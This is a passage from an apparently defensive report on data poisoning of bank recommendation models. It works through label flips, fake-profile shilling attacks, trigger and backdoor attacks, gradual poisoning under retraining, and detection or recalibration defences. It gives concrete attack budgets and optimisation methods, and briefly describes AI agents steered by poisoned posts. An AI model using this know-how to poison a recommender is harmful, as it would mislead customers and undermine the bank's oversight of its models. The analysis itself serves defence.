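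The 47 refusals reverse the ranking but cause a smaller calibration error than the 400 balanced records, which leave the ranking intact. A bank that monitored only ECE would therefore treat the less harmful attack as the more serious one. Accuracy would be even less useful, because it is 72.5% in all four cases. Both probabilities are always above 0.5, so the yes-or-no prediction is "accept" for every customer.

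### Random flips

The last row of the table follows from a short calculation. Suppose each label flips with probability η. A true acceptance stays an acceptance with probability 1 − η, and a true refusal becomes an acceptance with probability η. The expected share of recorded acceptances is therefore

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2η)(p − 0.5).

Every probability moves towards 0.5, and its distance from 0.5 is multiplied by 1 − 2η, where η is the share of labels that are wrong. At η = 0.1 the multiplier is 0.8, so 0.80 becomes 0.74 and 0.65 becomes 0.62. The bond fund's probability stays above the 0.70 threshold until one label in six is wrong.

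On average, the funds stay in the same order at any flip rate below one half, but the gap between them narrows from 0.15 with clean labels to 0.12 at η = 0.1 and 0.06 at η = 0.3. With only 200 offers per fund, chance also affects which labels flip, and at η = 0.3 it would reverse the order about one time in ten.

Real errors are often lopsided. A faulty app might fail to record some acceptances but never record a false one. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses a formula that covers this case. If a true refusal has probability α of being recorded as an acceptance, and a true acceptance has probability β of being recorded correctly, the expected share is α + (β − α)p. When the app loses 10% of acceptances, α is 0 and β is 0.9, and the two funds' shares fall to 0.72 and 0.585. The funds keep their order as long as β is larger than α and both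 funds have the same error rates. If the app lost 20% of acceptances for the bond fund alone, that fund's share would fall to 0.64 and it would rank second.

Chibane and colleagues describe three levels of label noise that match these cases: errors can be completely random, depend on the true label, or depend on both the true label and the features. Neither formula has any guarantees at the third level, which includes deliberate poisoning.

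### Why chosen flips can change the order

Diochnos generalizes the result for random flips to any rule that predicts yes or no. Let η be the probability that a label is flipped, and R the share of cases in which the rule gets the true label wrong. The rule disagrees with a recorded label either when the label is correct and the rule is wrong, with probability (1 − η)R, or when the label has flipped and the rule is right, with probability η(1 − R). The total probability of disagreement is η + (1 − 2η)R. At η = 0.1, a rule that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 18% of the recorded labels, and a rule that is wrong 20% of the time disagrees with 26%. Training that minimizes disagreements therefore still selects the better rule, given enough data. The sample size in Diochnos's guarantee grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², so it requires about 1.6 times as many examples at η = 0.1 as with no flips,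 and 6.25 times as many at η = 0.3.

This argument assumes that every label is equally likely to flip. Diochnos also constructs a case in which an attacker chooses the labels. In a smaller version, 1,000 customers are divided into 20 groups of 50. Everyone in a group responds in the same way, and the model learns the majority answer for each group. If an attacker flips 26 labels in each of two groups, 5.2% of the labels change and the model is wrong about 100 customers, or 10%. In general, an attacker has to flip the labels of slightly more than half the customers the model will get wrong. If the same 52 flips were random, each group would have about two or three, and almost certainly no majority would change. Groups that are already split need fewer flips. For example, six are enough if 30 of 50 customers accepted.

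Malicious classification noise, where an adversary controls a randomly chosen set of labels, lies between these two cases. Diochnos proves that the sample size sufficient for random flips is also sufficient here if a perfect rule exists. The proof starts with a dataset in which all the controlled labels have been flipped, then lets the adversary restore some of them. Each restored label removes one disagreement from the perfect rule's count and at most one from any other rule's, so any rule that had more disagreements than the perfect rule still does.

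Bank customers don't meet that condition, because no rule based on a segment's features can predict every response when 80% of the segment accepts and 20% declines. In the two-fund example, an adversary who controlled a random share η of the labels would mark every controlled bond offer as refused and every controlled equity offer as accepted. The expected acceptance shares would be 0.80(1 − η) for bonds and 0.65(1 − η) + η for equity. They cross when η is about 0.13, whereas a random flip rate would have to reach 0.5.

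An attacker can change the prediction for a single person by altering even fewer labels. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers such as a loan applicant who wants the model to approve one application. The models are linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and compare the total with a threshold. The paper defines robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits the altered data and gives the answer the attacker wants. In a dataset of handwritten digits, changing two training labels out of thousands was enough to change a prediction from 0 to 4. Across 15 public datasets, average robustness was as low as 3%.

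These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's power, because the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and a bank's training procedure might produce a different one. Gupta and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of labels is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, so their tool calculates upper and lower limits instead.

### When a model does not simply average

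The formula a/(n + m) holds only if the model gives every customer in the segment the same probability. A flexible model with hundreds of features can often find a pattern that separates the false records from the true ones, even if the pattern has nothing to do with investing.

Suppose the 47 false refusals came from accounts opened in the same month, and that three of the 200 real customers also opened accounts that month and all three accepted the bond fund. A decision tree can split the segment by opening month. The 50 accounts from that month then get a probability of 3/50 = 0.06, and the other customers get 157/197 = 0.80. The average log loss falls from 0.65 to 0.45, so training favours the split. The attack fails for most real customers, because the model still recommends the bond fund to them. But anyone else who opened an account in that month now gets 0.06 because of the false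 records. To affect the whole segment, an attacker has to make the false records resemble the real ones in every feature the model might use.

Averaging over conflicting labels makes a model less confident, but a flexible model can also memorise individual records, which leaves it overconfident. In an extreme case, the model finds the most similar past customer and copies that person's response with 100% confidence. If 80% of customers accept, the copied response matches the new customer's only 68% of the time, because both accept with probability 0.64 and both decline with probability 0.04. If 10% of past labels flip at random, the match rate falls to 64%, but the confidence stays at 100%.

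Most practical methods fall between these extremes. Limits on tree size, penalties on large parameters and averaging over many trees all push a model towards the simple average, though none guarantees it.

### Measurements of calibration under label noise

In *LWCal*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained random forests on nine yes-or-no tasks after flipping some of the labels, then tested the forests on clean labels. Six datasets were small public ones on subjects such as wine and breast cancer, three were artificial, and none was financial. The researchers flipped all labels with equal probability in half the runs and flipped positive labels more often in the other half.

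| Share of labels flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest's ECE | 0.158 | 0.197 | 0.212 | 0.185 |

Averaged over all these runs, the forests still ranked cases well but gave inaccurate probabilities, as the formula for random flips predicts. Their AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.900. Their ECE was 0.188, which means the probabilities were off by almost 19 percentage points on average.

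The sizes of the errors fit the formula less well. If the features almost determined the outcome and the forests simply averaged, symmetric flips would give an ECE close to the flip rate, 0.10 at 10% and 0.40 at 40%. The measured error was higher at 10% and much lower at 40%. Memorisation is one likely reason, since Liu and colleagues found that forests were overconfident in several probability bands at 20–30% noise, where averaging alone would have made them underconfident. Forests can also be miscalibrated on clean data, and the averages leave out the clean runs, so it is unclear how much of the error at 10% came from the flips. Gradient boosting, which includes XGBoost, was slightly better calibrated at 20–30% noise, with an ECE of 0.178 compared with 0.204 for the random forest.

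Newer models for tables also seem to keep their rankings and decisions under random noise. TabPFN, a pretrained neural network, reads a table of labelled records together with the new case instead of being trained on that table first. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026), its AUC did not fall even when 35% of the labels were flipped. In the simulations in *TabPFN* (2025), it came close to the best possible classifier with 30% of labels wrong, provided it had at least 5,000 examples. A simple linear method was not as robust in one of the two simulated settings. These tests scored rankings and yes-or-no decisions, so they are weak evidence that TabPFN's probabilities would stay accurate. The flips were also random, not chosen by an attacker.

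The clearest measurement of the error's direction comes from text rather than tables. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a model to pick from a list of options, such as the right department for a customer's message. They corrupted some of its 2,818 training labels and tested it on 1,065 clean examples.

| Wrong labels in training | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
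|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 points | 0.070 |
| 10%, scattered | 86.7% | −4.6 points | 0.064 |
| 20%, scattered | 83.5% | −12.3 points | 0.131 |
| 40%, scattered | 78.1% | −24.3 points | 0.244 |
| 20%, consistent | 79.4% | −7.2 points | 0.089 |

The model trained on clean labels was overconfident, and adding wrong labels made it underconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy but ignores their direction, so it did not show this change. At 10% noise, it was slightly lower than with clean labels.

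The drop in confidence is close to what averaging predicts. The clean model's mean confidence was 93.5%. Multiplying this by the share of labels left correct gives about 84%, 75% and 56% for the three levels of scattered noise, and the measured figures were 82%, 71% and 54%. Part of the drop may come from the training procedure, which also adjusted the model's confidence using a sample with the same share of wrong labels.

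The last row more closely resembles a targeted attack. Khan and Misri made these errors consistent by always replacing a given label with the same wrong option, the one that clean models most often confused with it. At the same 20% rate, consistent errors lowered accuracy by 7.4 points and scattered errors by 3.4, but the consistent errors caused a smaller ECE. The 47 refusals in the two-fund example show the same combination of worse decisions and milder damage to calibration. Each noisy row comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows mean little.

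### Recalibrating on the same false labels

A bank that finds its probabilities are off normally recalibrates by fitting a correction curve to recent outcomes. If those outcomes contain the same false labels, the correction can increase the error. After 47 false refusals, the model's probability for the bond fund is 0.648, which matches the rate in the records, so the curve corrects nothing and the model appears perfectly calibrated.

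Hanada and Futami tested how wrong labels affect recalibration when the model itself is sound. They trained six types of model on the original labels, then gave each new example labels from two to four simulated people who made mistakes at different rates. On a credit-default dataset, the average expected calibration error (ECE) against the true labels was 0.084 before recalibration. Temperature scaling, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor, raised it to 0.125 when fitted to the noisy labels. On a US mortgage dataset, the same procedure raised it from 0.064 to 0.153.

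Recalibration can appear to improve a model's probabilities while making them worse. In a separate test by Hanada and Futami on photographs that people had labelled, sometimes wrongly, recalibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.028 to 0.005 when measured against those labels, but increased it when measured against the reference labels. Collecting more examples of the same kind does not generally help, because the error comes from bias in the labels rather than from too few examples.

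Hanada and Futami can undo much of the damage by estimating how often each person mislabels an example and adjusting for it. On the credit-default data, their best correction reduced the ECE to 0.015. But the method compares several people's labels for the same example, and a bank normally has only one recorded response to each offer. The method also assumes that error rates depend only on the true label, which is untrue when someone has falsified the responses to one fund in one segment.

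Liu and colleagues' method needs only one label per record. It gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns a low probability, and it reduced the random forests' average ECE from 0.188 to 0.113. At 40% noise, however, it slightly increased the error. It also would not help much with the bond fund, because a model that has already learned 0.648 assigns the same probability to all 87 refusals. The method would therefore reduce the weight of the 40 real refusals as much as that of the 47 false ones.

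Verified labels work better than adjusting the weights or adding more unverified data. When Liu and colleagues fitted a standard correction curve, the average ECE was 0.147 with noisy labels and 0.057 with clean ones. A bank could get labels of that quality by asking a random sample of customers whether they really declined the fund.

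## How fake profiles change what other customers are recommended

The 47 false refusals in the two-fund example worked because the model gave everyone in a segment the same probability. Collaborative filtering doesn't need segments, because it connects customers through the products they own. A fake customer who buys two funds counts as evidence that the two go together, and the model applies that evidence to every real customer who owns one of them. Researchers call adding such fake customers a shilling attack or profile injection.

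### Three fake profiles in a small table

Suppose a bank has nine customers and four funds. Five customers own a share fund, and two of those five also own a global fund. The other four customers own a bond fund, and nobody owns the fourth fund, a niche fund. An attacker adds three fake profiles, each with one purchase of the share fund and one of the niche fund.

| Customers | Share fund | Global fund | Niche fund | Bond fund |
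|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 real | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 real | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 real | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 fake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bank uses matrix factorisation with two numbers per vector and no penalty on large values. When the model is trained only on the real customers, it gives the share fund the vector (0.89, 0), the global fund (0.45, 0), the niche fund (0, 0) and the bond fund (0, 1). A customer who owns only the share fund also has the vector (0.89, 0). The global fund therefore scores 0.89 × 0.45 = 0.40 for that customer and the niche fund scores 0, so the bank recommends the global fund.

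Adding the fake profiles shrinks the global fund's vector to (0.23, 0) and increases the niche fund's to (0.39, 0). The same customer's scores are now 0.20 for the global fund and 0.35 for the niche fund, so the bank recommends the niche fund. For the two customers who own both the share fund and the global fund, the niche fund's score rises from 0 to 0.44, which also puts it first among the funds they don't own. Nothing changes for the four bond customers.

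Fake profiles work through the same averaging as contradictory records. Originally, two of the five owners of the share fund also held the global fund. The fake profiles add three owners who don't hold it, so the proportion falls to two in eight, while three in eight now appear to hold the niche fund.

In this layout, the niche fund overtakes the global fund once the fake customers who hold it with the share fund outnumber the real customers who hold the global fund with the share fund. The total number of share fund owners doesn't affect the order. If 3,000 people owned only the share fund, three fake profiles would still be enough, although both scores would be tiny and the niche fund would have to outrank other funds in a real catalogue.

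### The attacker's problem as two nested optimisations

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, write the attacker's problem as one optimisation inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

Outer problem: choose fake records F, within the budget, to maximise A(θ*(F)).

Inner problem: θ*(F) is the set of parameters θ that minimises L(D + F, θ).

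Here D is the real data, L is the training loss and A measures the attacker's success, for example the number of real customers who see the target fund in their top ten. The inner problem is the bank's ordinary training. The attacker works on the outer problem and has to predict how each possible set of fake records would change the trained model.

In the small table, the attacker could instead pair the niche fund with the bond fund. After retraining, the niche fund would rank first for the four bond customers. Pairing it with the share fund reaches five customers, so the attacker would do better with that pairing. Trying every option is impossible when there are many products, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten products out of 1,000, and each would need its own training run.

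Researchers therefore use two shortcuts. They train a substitute model on whatever similar data they can get, since an outsider can't retrain the bank's model. They also use projected gradient descent, which treats each 0 or 1 in a fake profile as a continuous number, calculates and makes the small changes that would most help the target product, and then converts the result back to zeros and ones.

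### Estimating the effect of one record

An influence function estimates how much one extra record would change a trained model, without retraining it. At the end of training, the average loss is at its minimum, so its slope is zero. A new record with weight ε adds εg to that slope, where g is the slope of the record's own loss. In a model with one parameter, the parameter changes by −εg/H to bring the total slope back to zero, where H is the curvature of the average loss. With many parameters, g is a list of slopes, H is a matrix and the change is −εH⁻¹g. Adding one record to n existing ones corresponds to ε = 1/n.

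The bond fund from the two-fund example had 160 acceptances in 200 offers, so its acceptance probability p was 0.80. For one false refusal, the gradient is g = 1/(1 − p) = 5, and the curvature is H = 1/(p(1 − p)) = 6.25. The estimated change in p is −5/(200 × 6.25) = −0.0040. Retraining gives p = 160/201 = 0.7960, which matches the estimate to four decimal places.

The estimate is less accurate for groups of records because it doesn't account for each further refusal having a smaller effect than the one before. For 47 refusals, it predicts a fall of 0.188, to 0.612, but the true figure is 0.648. It also predicts that 38 refusals would be enough to put the equity fund first, when 47 are needed. Large neural models add another source of error because H is too big to compute exactly and their loss rarely has a single, well-defined minimum.

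Attackers can use such estimates to decide which records to write. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024) applies them to a related attack, which changes a real user's history to alter that user's recommendations. Zhu, Jiang and Chai use them to strengthen fake profiles that a generative model has already made realistic.

### From random profiles to optimised ones

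The earliest attacks built fake profiles from a fixed template. Each profile gave the target product the highest possible rating and rated some filler products to make the account look ordinary. In a random attack, the filler ratings follow the distribution of all ratings on the site. In an average attack, each filler product gets a rating close to its own average, which looks more natural but requires more knowledge. A bandwagon attack gives top ratings to popular products, so that the fake profile resembles as many real ones as possible. The profiles in the small table are a purchase-only version of the bandwagon attack, since the share fund is the most widely held.

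These recipes had limits. According to *Item Anomaly Detection Based on Dynamic Partition for Time Series*, the average attack works against recommenders that compare users but not those that compare products. The recipes also needed many accounts. *Multi-criteria group shilling attacks* reports that earlier studies found fake profiles very effective when they numbered 5–10% of users. Wang and colleagues add that a fixed recipe becomes easy to spot once defenders know its pattern.

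Li and colleagues (2016) replaced the recipes with optimisation, using gradients to solve the nested problem for matrix factorisation. Huang and colleagues (2021) did the same for recommenders built on deep neural networks. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much these changes helped by comparing old and new attacks, including its own method, RAGAN, on Amazon reviews of musical instruments by 1,429 users. Each attack could add fake profiles equal to 3% of the users, or about 43. The table gives the share of real users who then saw the target product in their top ten recommendations. NCF is a recommender that combines the vectors with a neural network.

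| Attack | Matrix factorisation | NCF | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Bandwagon | 29.7% | 15.1% | 7.2% |
| Li and colleagues, 2016 | 39.0% | 16.3% | 8.9% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | 43.8% | 25.3% | 15.1% |
| RAGAN, 2025 | 63.1% | 42.1% | 25.7% |

The 2016 attack, which Li and colleagues designed for matrix factorisation, clearly beat the recipes on that model but barely beat them on NCF. The comparison has no results for these three recommenders without an attack, so it shows which attack was stronger but not how much of each figure the fake profiles caused.

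### Recent attacks and their budgets

RAGAN adds reviews to the fake ratings, written by a language model that is given real reviews of similar products as examples. One part of the system then adjusts the fake profiles to promote the target product on a substitute recommender, while another classifies profiles as real or fake. Yang and colleagues also attacked DeepCoNN, a recommender that uses review text. Without an attack, no user saw the target product. With fake profiles equal to 0.5% of users, about seven accounts, 33% of users saw it on the musical instruments data and 8% on a sample from the review site Yelp.

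These results depend on conditions that favour the attacker. In the main tests, the attacker had all the training data. With half of it, RAGAN's success on matrix factorisation fell only modestly, from 63.1% to 57.8%, but half of a bank's customer records is far more than an outsider could expect to see. The datasets were also very small, and few banks ask customers to review funds.

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used larger datasets and far smaller budgets. A product far from people's interests is hard to promote directly, so the attack selects a second product, the trigger, which is easier to promote to the targeted users, and puts both products in the fake profiles. As the trigger rises in the rankings, the first product rises with it. To find a trigger, IndirectAD tries one step of optimisation on each candidate and picks the one that responds most.

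The table shows results for matrix factorisation with a nominal budget of 0.1% of users. The percentages are the share of targeted users who saw the product in their top 20 recommendations. Direct injection is an earlier attack that promotes the product without a trigger.

| Dataset | Real users | Fake profiles | No attack | Direct injection | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 21,965 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
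| Amazon arts and crafts | 19,008 | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Steam games | 31,971 | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens films | 6,040 | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |

IndirectAD succeeded where the earlier attack mostly failed, but it reached few people. The smallest step between the reported percentages implies about 1,050 targeted book readers, so 1.14% is about 12 of them. In a related test on the books data, the target's average position stayed near 20,300th out of 20,679, although a few readers saw it in their top 20. The film results are also less certain than they appear in the table. Another recommender, Mult-VAE, showed the target film to 6.4% of users in one run without an attack and 7.0% in another. That 0.6-point difference is larger than the 0.3 points that IndirectAD added.

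Some recent attacks use diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from data and can then generate new examples. *DIFshilling* (2025) creates histories that resemble real ones by adding noise to those of active real users and then removing it. Its training loss measures only how well the model predicts the noise, so training does not involve nested optimisation or depend on a particular recommender. On ML100K, a small film dataset, the attack made one recommender show the target product 15 times as often. This multiple can exaggerate the attack's reach, because a product that one user in 1,000 saw before would still reach only 15. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive* (2025) adds direct control over the target product to a diffusion model and reports stronger promotion than earlier attacks on five recommenders.

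An attack can use as few as one fake account. In *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li et al. (2025) added one fake user to recommenders of the same kind as LightGCN. They report that the target products reached at least 50% exposure among 99% of the targeted users. Counting accounts can understate the size of such an attack, because one account can hold many purchases.

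### How much lists change without an attacker

Other customers' recommendations can also change without any attempt at manipulation. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, Oh et al. (2022) trained four neural recommenders on all their data, then retrained them after deleting one random interaction by one user. They fixed every random choice in training, so identical data would have produced identical lists. They compared the lists using rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top positions. It is 1 for identical lists and about 0.5 for two lists in random order.

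On a dataset of 192,602 visits to places, the average overlap after one deletion ranged from 0.78 to 0.93, depending on the recommender. Accuracy hardly changed. In one comparison, a model put the correct next item in its top ten 89.8% of the time before the deletion and 89.7% after. Oh and colleagues give two reasons for the instability. Training processes the data in small batches, so a change in one batch alters every later update. It also rewards the model only for ranking the correct next item highly, so the order of the other items can change.

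Some interactions affect recommendations much more than others. Oh and colleagues linked each interaction to the same user's next one and to the next one involving the same item, then deleted the interaction with the most descendants in this network. For the recommender that had been most stable under random deletion, the overlap fell from 0.93 to 0.67. Replacing that interaction's item with an unpopular one reduced the overlap to 0.52, almost the level of random order. They also deleted the record that a method related to influence functions rated as most important for training. This changed the same recommender's lists less than a random deletion did, so a record that helps a model learn doesn't necessarily change its rankings.

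*FINEST* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to make recommendation lists more stable. Randomly deleting 0.1% of the 1.3 million interactions in a music dataset left three recommenders' top-ten lists with, on average, only four or five of their original items. Its method fine-tunes a trained model while repeatedly altering a random 1% of interactions, and penalises changes to the order of the top items. This raised the overlap to between six and eight items, with no loss of accuracy.

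These experiments show that lists are fragile, but not that an attacker can control them. A different random seed might rearrange the lists as much as a deleted record does, but the experiments kept the seeds fixed and so couldn't test this. Random rearrangement doesn't favour a chosen fund, and it makes the attacker's predictions less reliable. It could still help an attacker indirectly, because a bank whose lists change at every retraining may not notice one more change. Simpler methods are probably more stable. For example, a list of the most bought funds changes only when the counts change enough to swap two positions.

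### Would these attacks work on financial products?

The attacks above promoted books, games, films and similar products, so we can only infer whether they would work with funds. The main obstacle is still the cost of opening bank accounts. On FAR-Trans, an attacker would need 29 accounts for a budget of 0.1% of customers, and about 870 for RAGAN's main budget of 3%. Mao and colleagues accept that a low budget does not remove the cost of registering accounts or the risk of fraud detection.

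The returns may also be poor. In the books experiment, ten fake profiles reached about 12 targeted readers. At the same rate, 29 accounts would reach about 35 customers. If each account made 13 purchases of €100, the attacker would tie up €37,700. Even if all 35 invested €5,000 each in the fund, an annual fee of 1% would earn its issuer €1,750 a year. A more effective attack would improve the return.

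Attackers also know less about banks. Amazon and Steam data are public, so attackers can easily train a substitute model, but an outsider attacking a bank would probably have to train one on another institution's data. Mao and colleagues warn that data from an unrelated platform may make the fake profiles less effective. Zeng and colleagues point out that manipulation in finance also has to look plausible, and a bank that filters recommendations by risk profile won't show a risky fund to a cautious customer, however high its score.

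In a small catalogue, an attacker gains less from getting a fund onto a customer's list. If a bank sells 50 funds and shows each customer ten, the average fund already appears on a fifth of the lists. Each fund also tends to have more real buyers, whose records should dilute the false ones, but the evidence for dilution is mixed. RAGAN did worse on the Yelp data, which had about twice as many reviews per product as the other two datasets, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this density is one reason. But IndirectAD used only three fake profiles to raise a target film's exposure by 1.2 points on matrix factorisation, even though the film dataset has over 200 ratings per film.

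Thinly traded funds look more vulnerable because a few purchases can determine most of a fund's vector. Many customers also trade so rarely that their vectors depend on little data. However, an obscure product has to rise further in the rankings to be recommended. When Mao and colleagues targeted a random third of book readers, exposure rose from 0% to 0.40% for fairly popular books but reached only 0.15% for books in the less popular half. A thinly traded fund's vector may therefore be easy to change, but the fund may still be hard to lift into the top ten unless the catalogue is small.

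Recommenders that copy successful investors could give an attacker much more influence. In the method by Unno and colleagues, an attacker who got one account into the group of experts would affect everyone's list. An account needs real gains to join the group, but someone with several accounts could place a different risky bet with each and expect some to succeed by luck.

The scoring formula would then multiply the account's influence, because it counts purchases regardless of size. An account with a 40% return and 50 small purchases of one fund would add 20 points to the fund's score, as much as 25 investors with the same return who each bought it twice. This is inferred from the formula, since Unno and colleagues did not test false records. A simple safeguard would be to count each investor's purchases of a fund only once, which would cut that account's contribution from 20 points to 0.4.

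## How corruption builds up when the model is retrained

The examples so far treat training as a single event, but a bank may update its model every month, every day or even within seconds. Poison in one update can affect later ones in two ways. First, the new version may start from the old version's parameters. Second, the old version's recommendations influence which products customers see, and therefore which responses the bank records next.

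### What carries over between versions

Some operators retrain from scratch on a rolling window, such as the last 12 months of records. A false record then counts in full at every retraining until it leaves the window. Others continue from the existing parameters. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a common form of this, in which training minimises the loss on the new data plus a penalty for moving away from the old parameters. For a model that estimates one acceptance rate by squared error, with a penalty of strength h, the update is

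new estimate = (rate in the new records + h × old estimate) / (1 + h).

With h = 3, the new estimate is a quarter of this month's rate plus three quarters of the old estimate. When h is large, false records change the estimate slowly, and their effect fades equally slowly.

Suppose customers really accept 80% of offers for a bond fund, and the bank updates its estimate monthly with h = 3. One attacker makes half of the first month's responses false refusals and then stops, so the recorded rate is 40% that month and 80% afterwards. A second attacker makes one in eight responses a false refusal every month, so the recorded rate is always 70%.

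| After month | Estimate after one burst | Estimate under steady poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.725 | 0.756 |
| 3 | 0.744 | 0.742 |
| 6 | 0.776 | 0.718 |
| 12 | 0.796 | 0.703 |

The error from the burst shrinks by a quarter each month. Under steady poisoning, the estimate converges to 0.70, and h affects only how quickly it converges.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, use a similar update rule to study an attacker who watches the model learn and chooses each false record accordingly. They assume the attacker sees everything about the training because they want a limit that holds in the worst case. A bank's customer sees far less, but he can check each month whether a rival fund has disappeared from his recommendations and stop paying for false records once it has.

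### How the model's own recommendations delay the correction

In the two-fund example, customers had accepted 160 of 200 bond fund offers and 130 of 200 equity fund offers. Suppose an employee adds 60 false refusals of the bond fund. Its recorded share of accepted offers falls to 160/260 = 0.615, below the equity fund's 0.65. The bank makes 200 offers a month in this segment, retrains monthly on all its records, and gives 90% of the offers to whichever fund ranks first.

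The bank now offers the bond fund to 20 customers a month, instead of the 180 it would if the fund were in first place. On average 16 of the 20 accept, which raises the fund's estimated acceptance rate to 176/280 = 0.629 after one month. The bond fund draws level with the equity fund after three months and overtakes it in the fourth. If the bank had split its offers equally, the bond fund would have had 80 acceptances from 100 offers in the first month and regained first place immediately, at 240/360 = 0.667. If the bank offered only the top fund, it would get no new responses for the bond fund, and the estimate would stay at 0.615.

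Small errors are less likely to last. With 47 false refusals, the bond fund's share is 0.648, only just below the equity fund's. Even if the bank then offers only the equity fund, there is a nearly even chance that random variation will take that fund's share below 0.648 within a month, and the bank will offer the bond fund again. An attacker who wants a lasting effect therefore needs to add enough false refusals to put the bond fund's share well below the equity fund's.

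The loop also means that the employee would need to add only 5 false refusals a month to keep the bond fund's share of offers low, compared with 24 if the bank split its offers equally. It doesn't reduce the work for an outsider, because a fake customer can refuse the bond fund only when the bank offers it. The fake accounts need about 50 offers a month to collect 5 refusals when the fund makes up a tenth of offers, and 48 to collect 24 when offers are split equally.

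In collaborative filtering, low exposure delays the correction and also creates apparent evidence against a fund, because the purchase table has the same 0 for a fund the customer never saw as for one they rejected. The loop can also promote a fund. If fake purchases push it into more lists, some real customers will buy it, and their purchases help to keep it there.

*The Like Trap* (2026) measured a loop of this kind outside finance. AI agents used a service that recommended posts similar to ones they had liked, and the attacker prepared poisoned posts in five stages. As the agents liked early-stage posts, the service began to show them later ones. Posts from the last stage first filled half of a ten-post list between rounds 179 and 248 of 400, depending on which language model the agents used. Investors go through far fewer rounds with a recommender, though. At one round a month, 179 rounds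 would take almost 15 years.

### Zhan and colleagues' test of gradual poisoning

Zhan, Zhang and Zhou tested gradual poisoning in a small 2024 experiment, described in *Effectiveness Evaluation of Black-Box Data Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Models*. They trained a neural network on 100 artificial data points with two features each, then updated it repeatedly, adding five poisoned points per round. They reported an "attack result" of 0% after one round, 0.21% after five, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen.

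Zeng and colleagues call these figures misclassification rates. They argue that the same method could slowly shift a credit or fraud model while its headline accuracy appeared stable.

The numbers are weak evidence. Zhan and colleagues do not define their measure, and it can't be the error rate on the 100 points they set aside, because a single mistake there would already be 1%. They also mention no new honest data, and by round 15 the attacker had supplied 75 points against the original 100, or 43% of everything the model had seen. In a bank, genuine customers would keep adding records during those rounds. The experiment illustrates how a boundary can move in small steps, but it gives little indication of how fast this would happen in a bank.

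*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack with a preparatory phase. The early poisoned batches leave accuracy unchanged but make the model more vulnerable, so one later batch does much more damage.

### When honest records dilute the poison

Honest data dilutes the corruption if the attacker stops and honest responses to the same product continue to arrive. Hu and Duan prove a version of this for linear models. If an attacker corrupts the labels in K out of T updates, and a check rejects the most extreme updates, the bound on the remaining error scales as K²/T. If the attacker poisons twice as many updates, it therefore takes four times as many total updates to reach the same bound. The proof assumes that customers' real behaviour does not change and that the updates keep providing information about every feature that matters.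 A feedback loop undermines the second assumption, because a fund that nobody sees generates no new information.

If the attacker poisons a constant share of updates, the result depends on the direction of the errors. Hu and Duan show that limited random errors still average out, even when every update contains some. Errors that consistently push in one direction are not guaranteed to average out, because the model can't distinguish them from a real change in customers' behaviour.

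False refusals must make up more than 18.75% of all responses every month to keep the bond fund's recorded share below 0.65. Steady poisoning is therefore most practical against products with few customers, where a single burst also takes longest to fade.

Deleting old records makes a one-time attack more damaging but shortens its effect. Suppose a fund gets 100 real responses a month, 80 of them acceptances, and an attacker adds 60 false refusals once. The recorded acceptance rate falls from 0.80 to 960/1,260 = 0.76 in a 12-month window, and to 240/360 = 0.67 in a three-month window, but the shorter window removes the false records nine months sooner. If the attacker adds false records at a steady rate, the length of the window makes no difference in the long run, because real and false records expire at the same rate.

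### Why comparing successive versions misses slow change

A bank might block any new version whose estimate differs from the previous version's by more than 0.03. In the monthly table above, this rule would catch the burst, which moves the estimate by 0.10 in one month. It would miss the steady attack, whose largest monthly change is 0.025, in the first month. After a year, the steady attack has lowered the estimate by 0.097 without breaking the rule. Comparing the current version with a copy frozen before the attack would reveal the whole fall.

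Tightening the rule to 0.02 creates another problem. In the second month after the burst, the estimate recovers from 0.700 to 0.725, the same size as the change in the first month of the steady attack. Hu and Duan call this an attribution dilemma. A large change may come from false records damaging the model or from honest records repairing it.

Hu and Duan's solution combines the last two updates and mathematically removes the influence of everything before them. If the resulting score is far above its recent average, the system discards the two latest versions of the model, because either update could be the poisoned one. They tested this on image classifiers that learned from 100 batches in sequence, 10 of them poisoned. The check found every poisoned batch. On the dataset with more image categories, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model.

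Accuracy alone would have been a poor way to detect the attacks in that test, because it stayed "deceptively stable" during them. But the method suits rare, large attacks. Steady poisoning raises the recent average against which the check compares each score. Hu and Duan also note that if almost every batch contains poison, rejecting suspicious batches means rejecting almost all the data.

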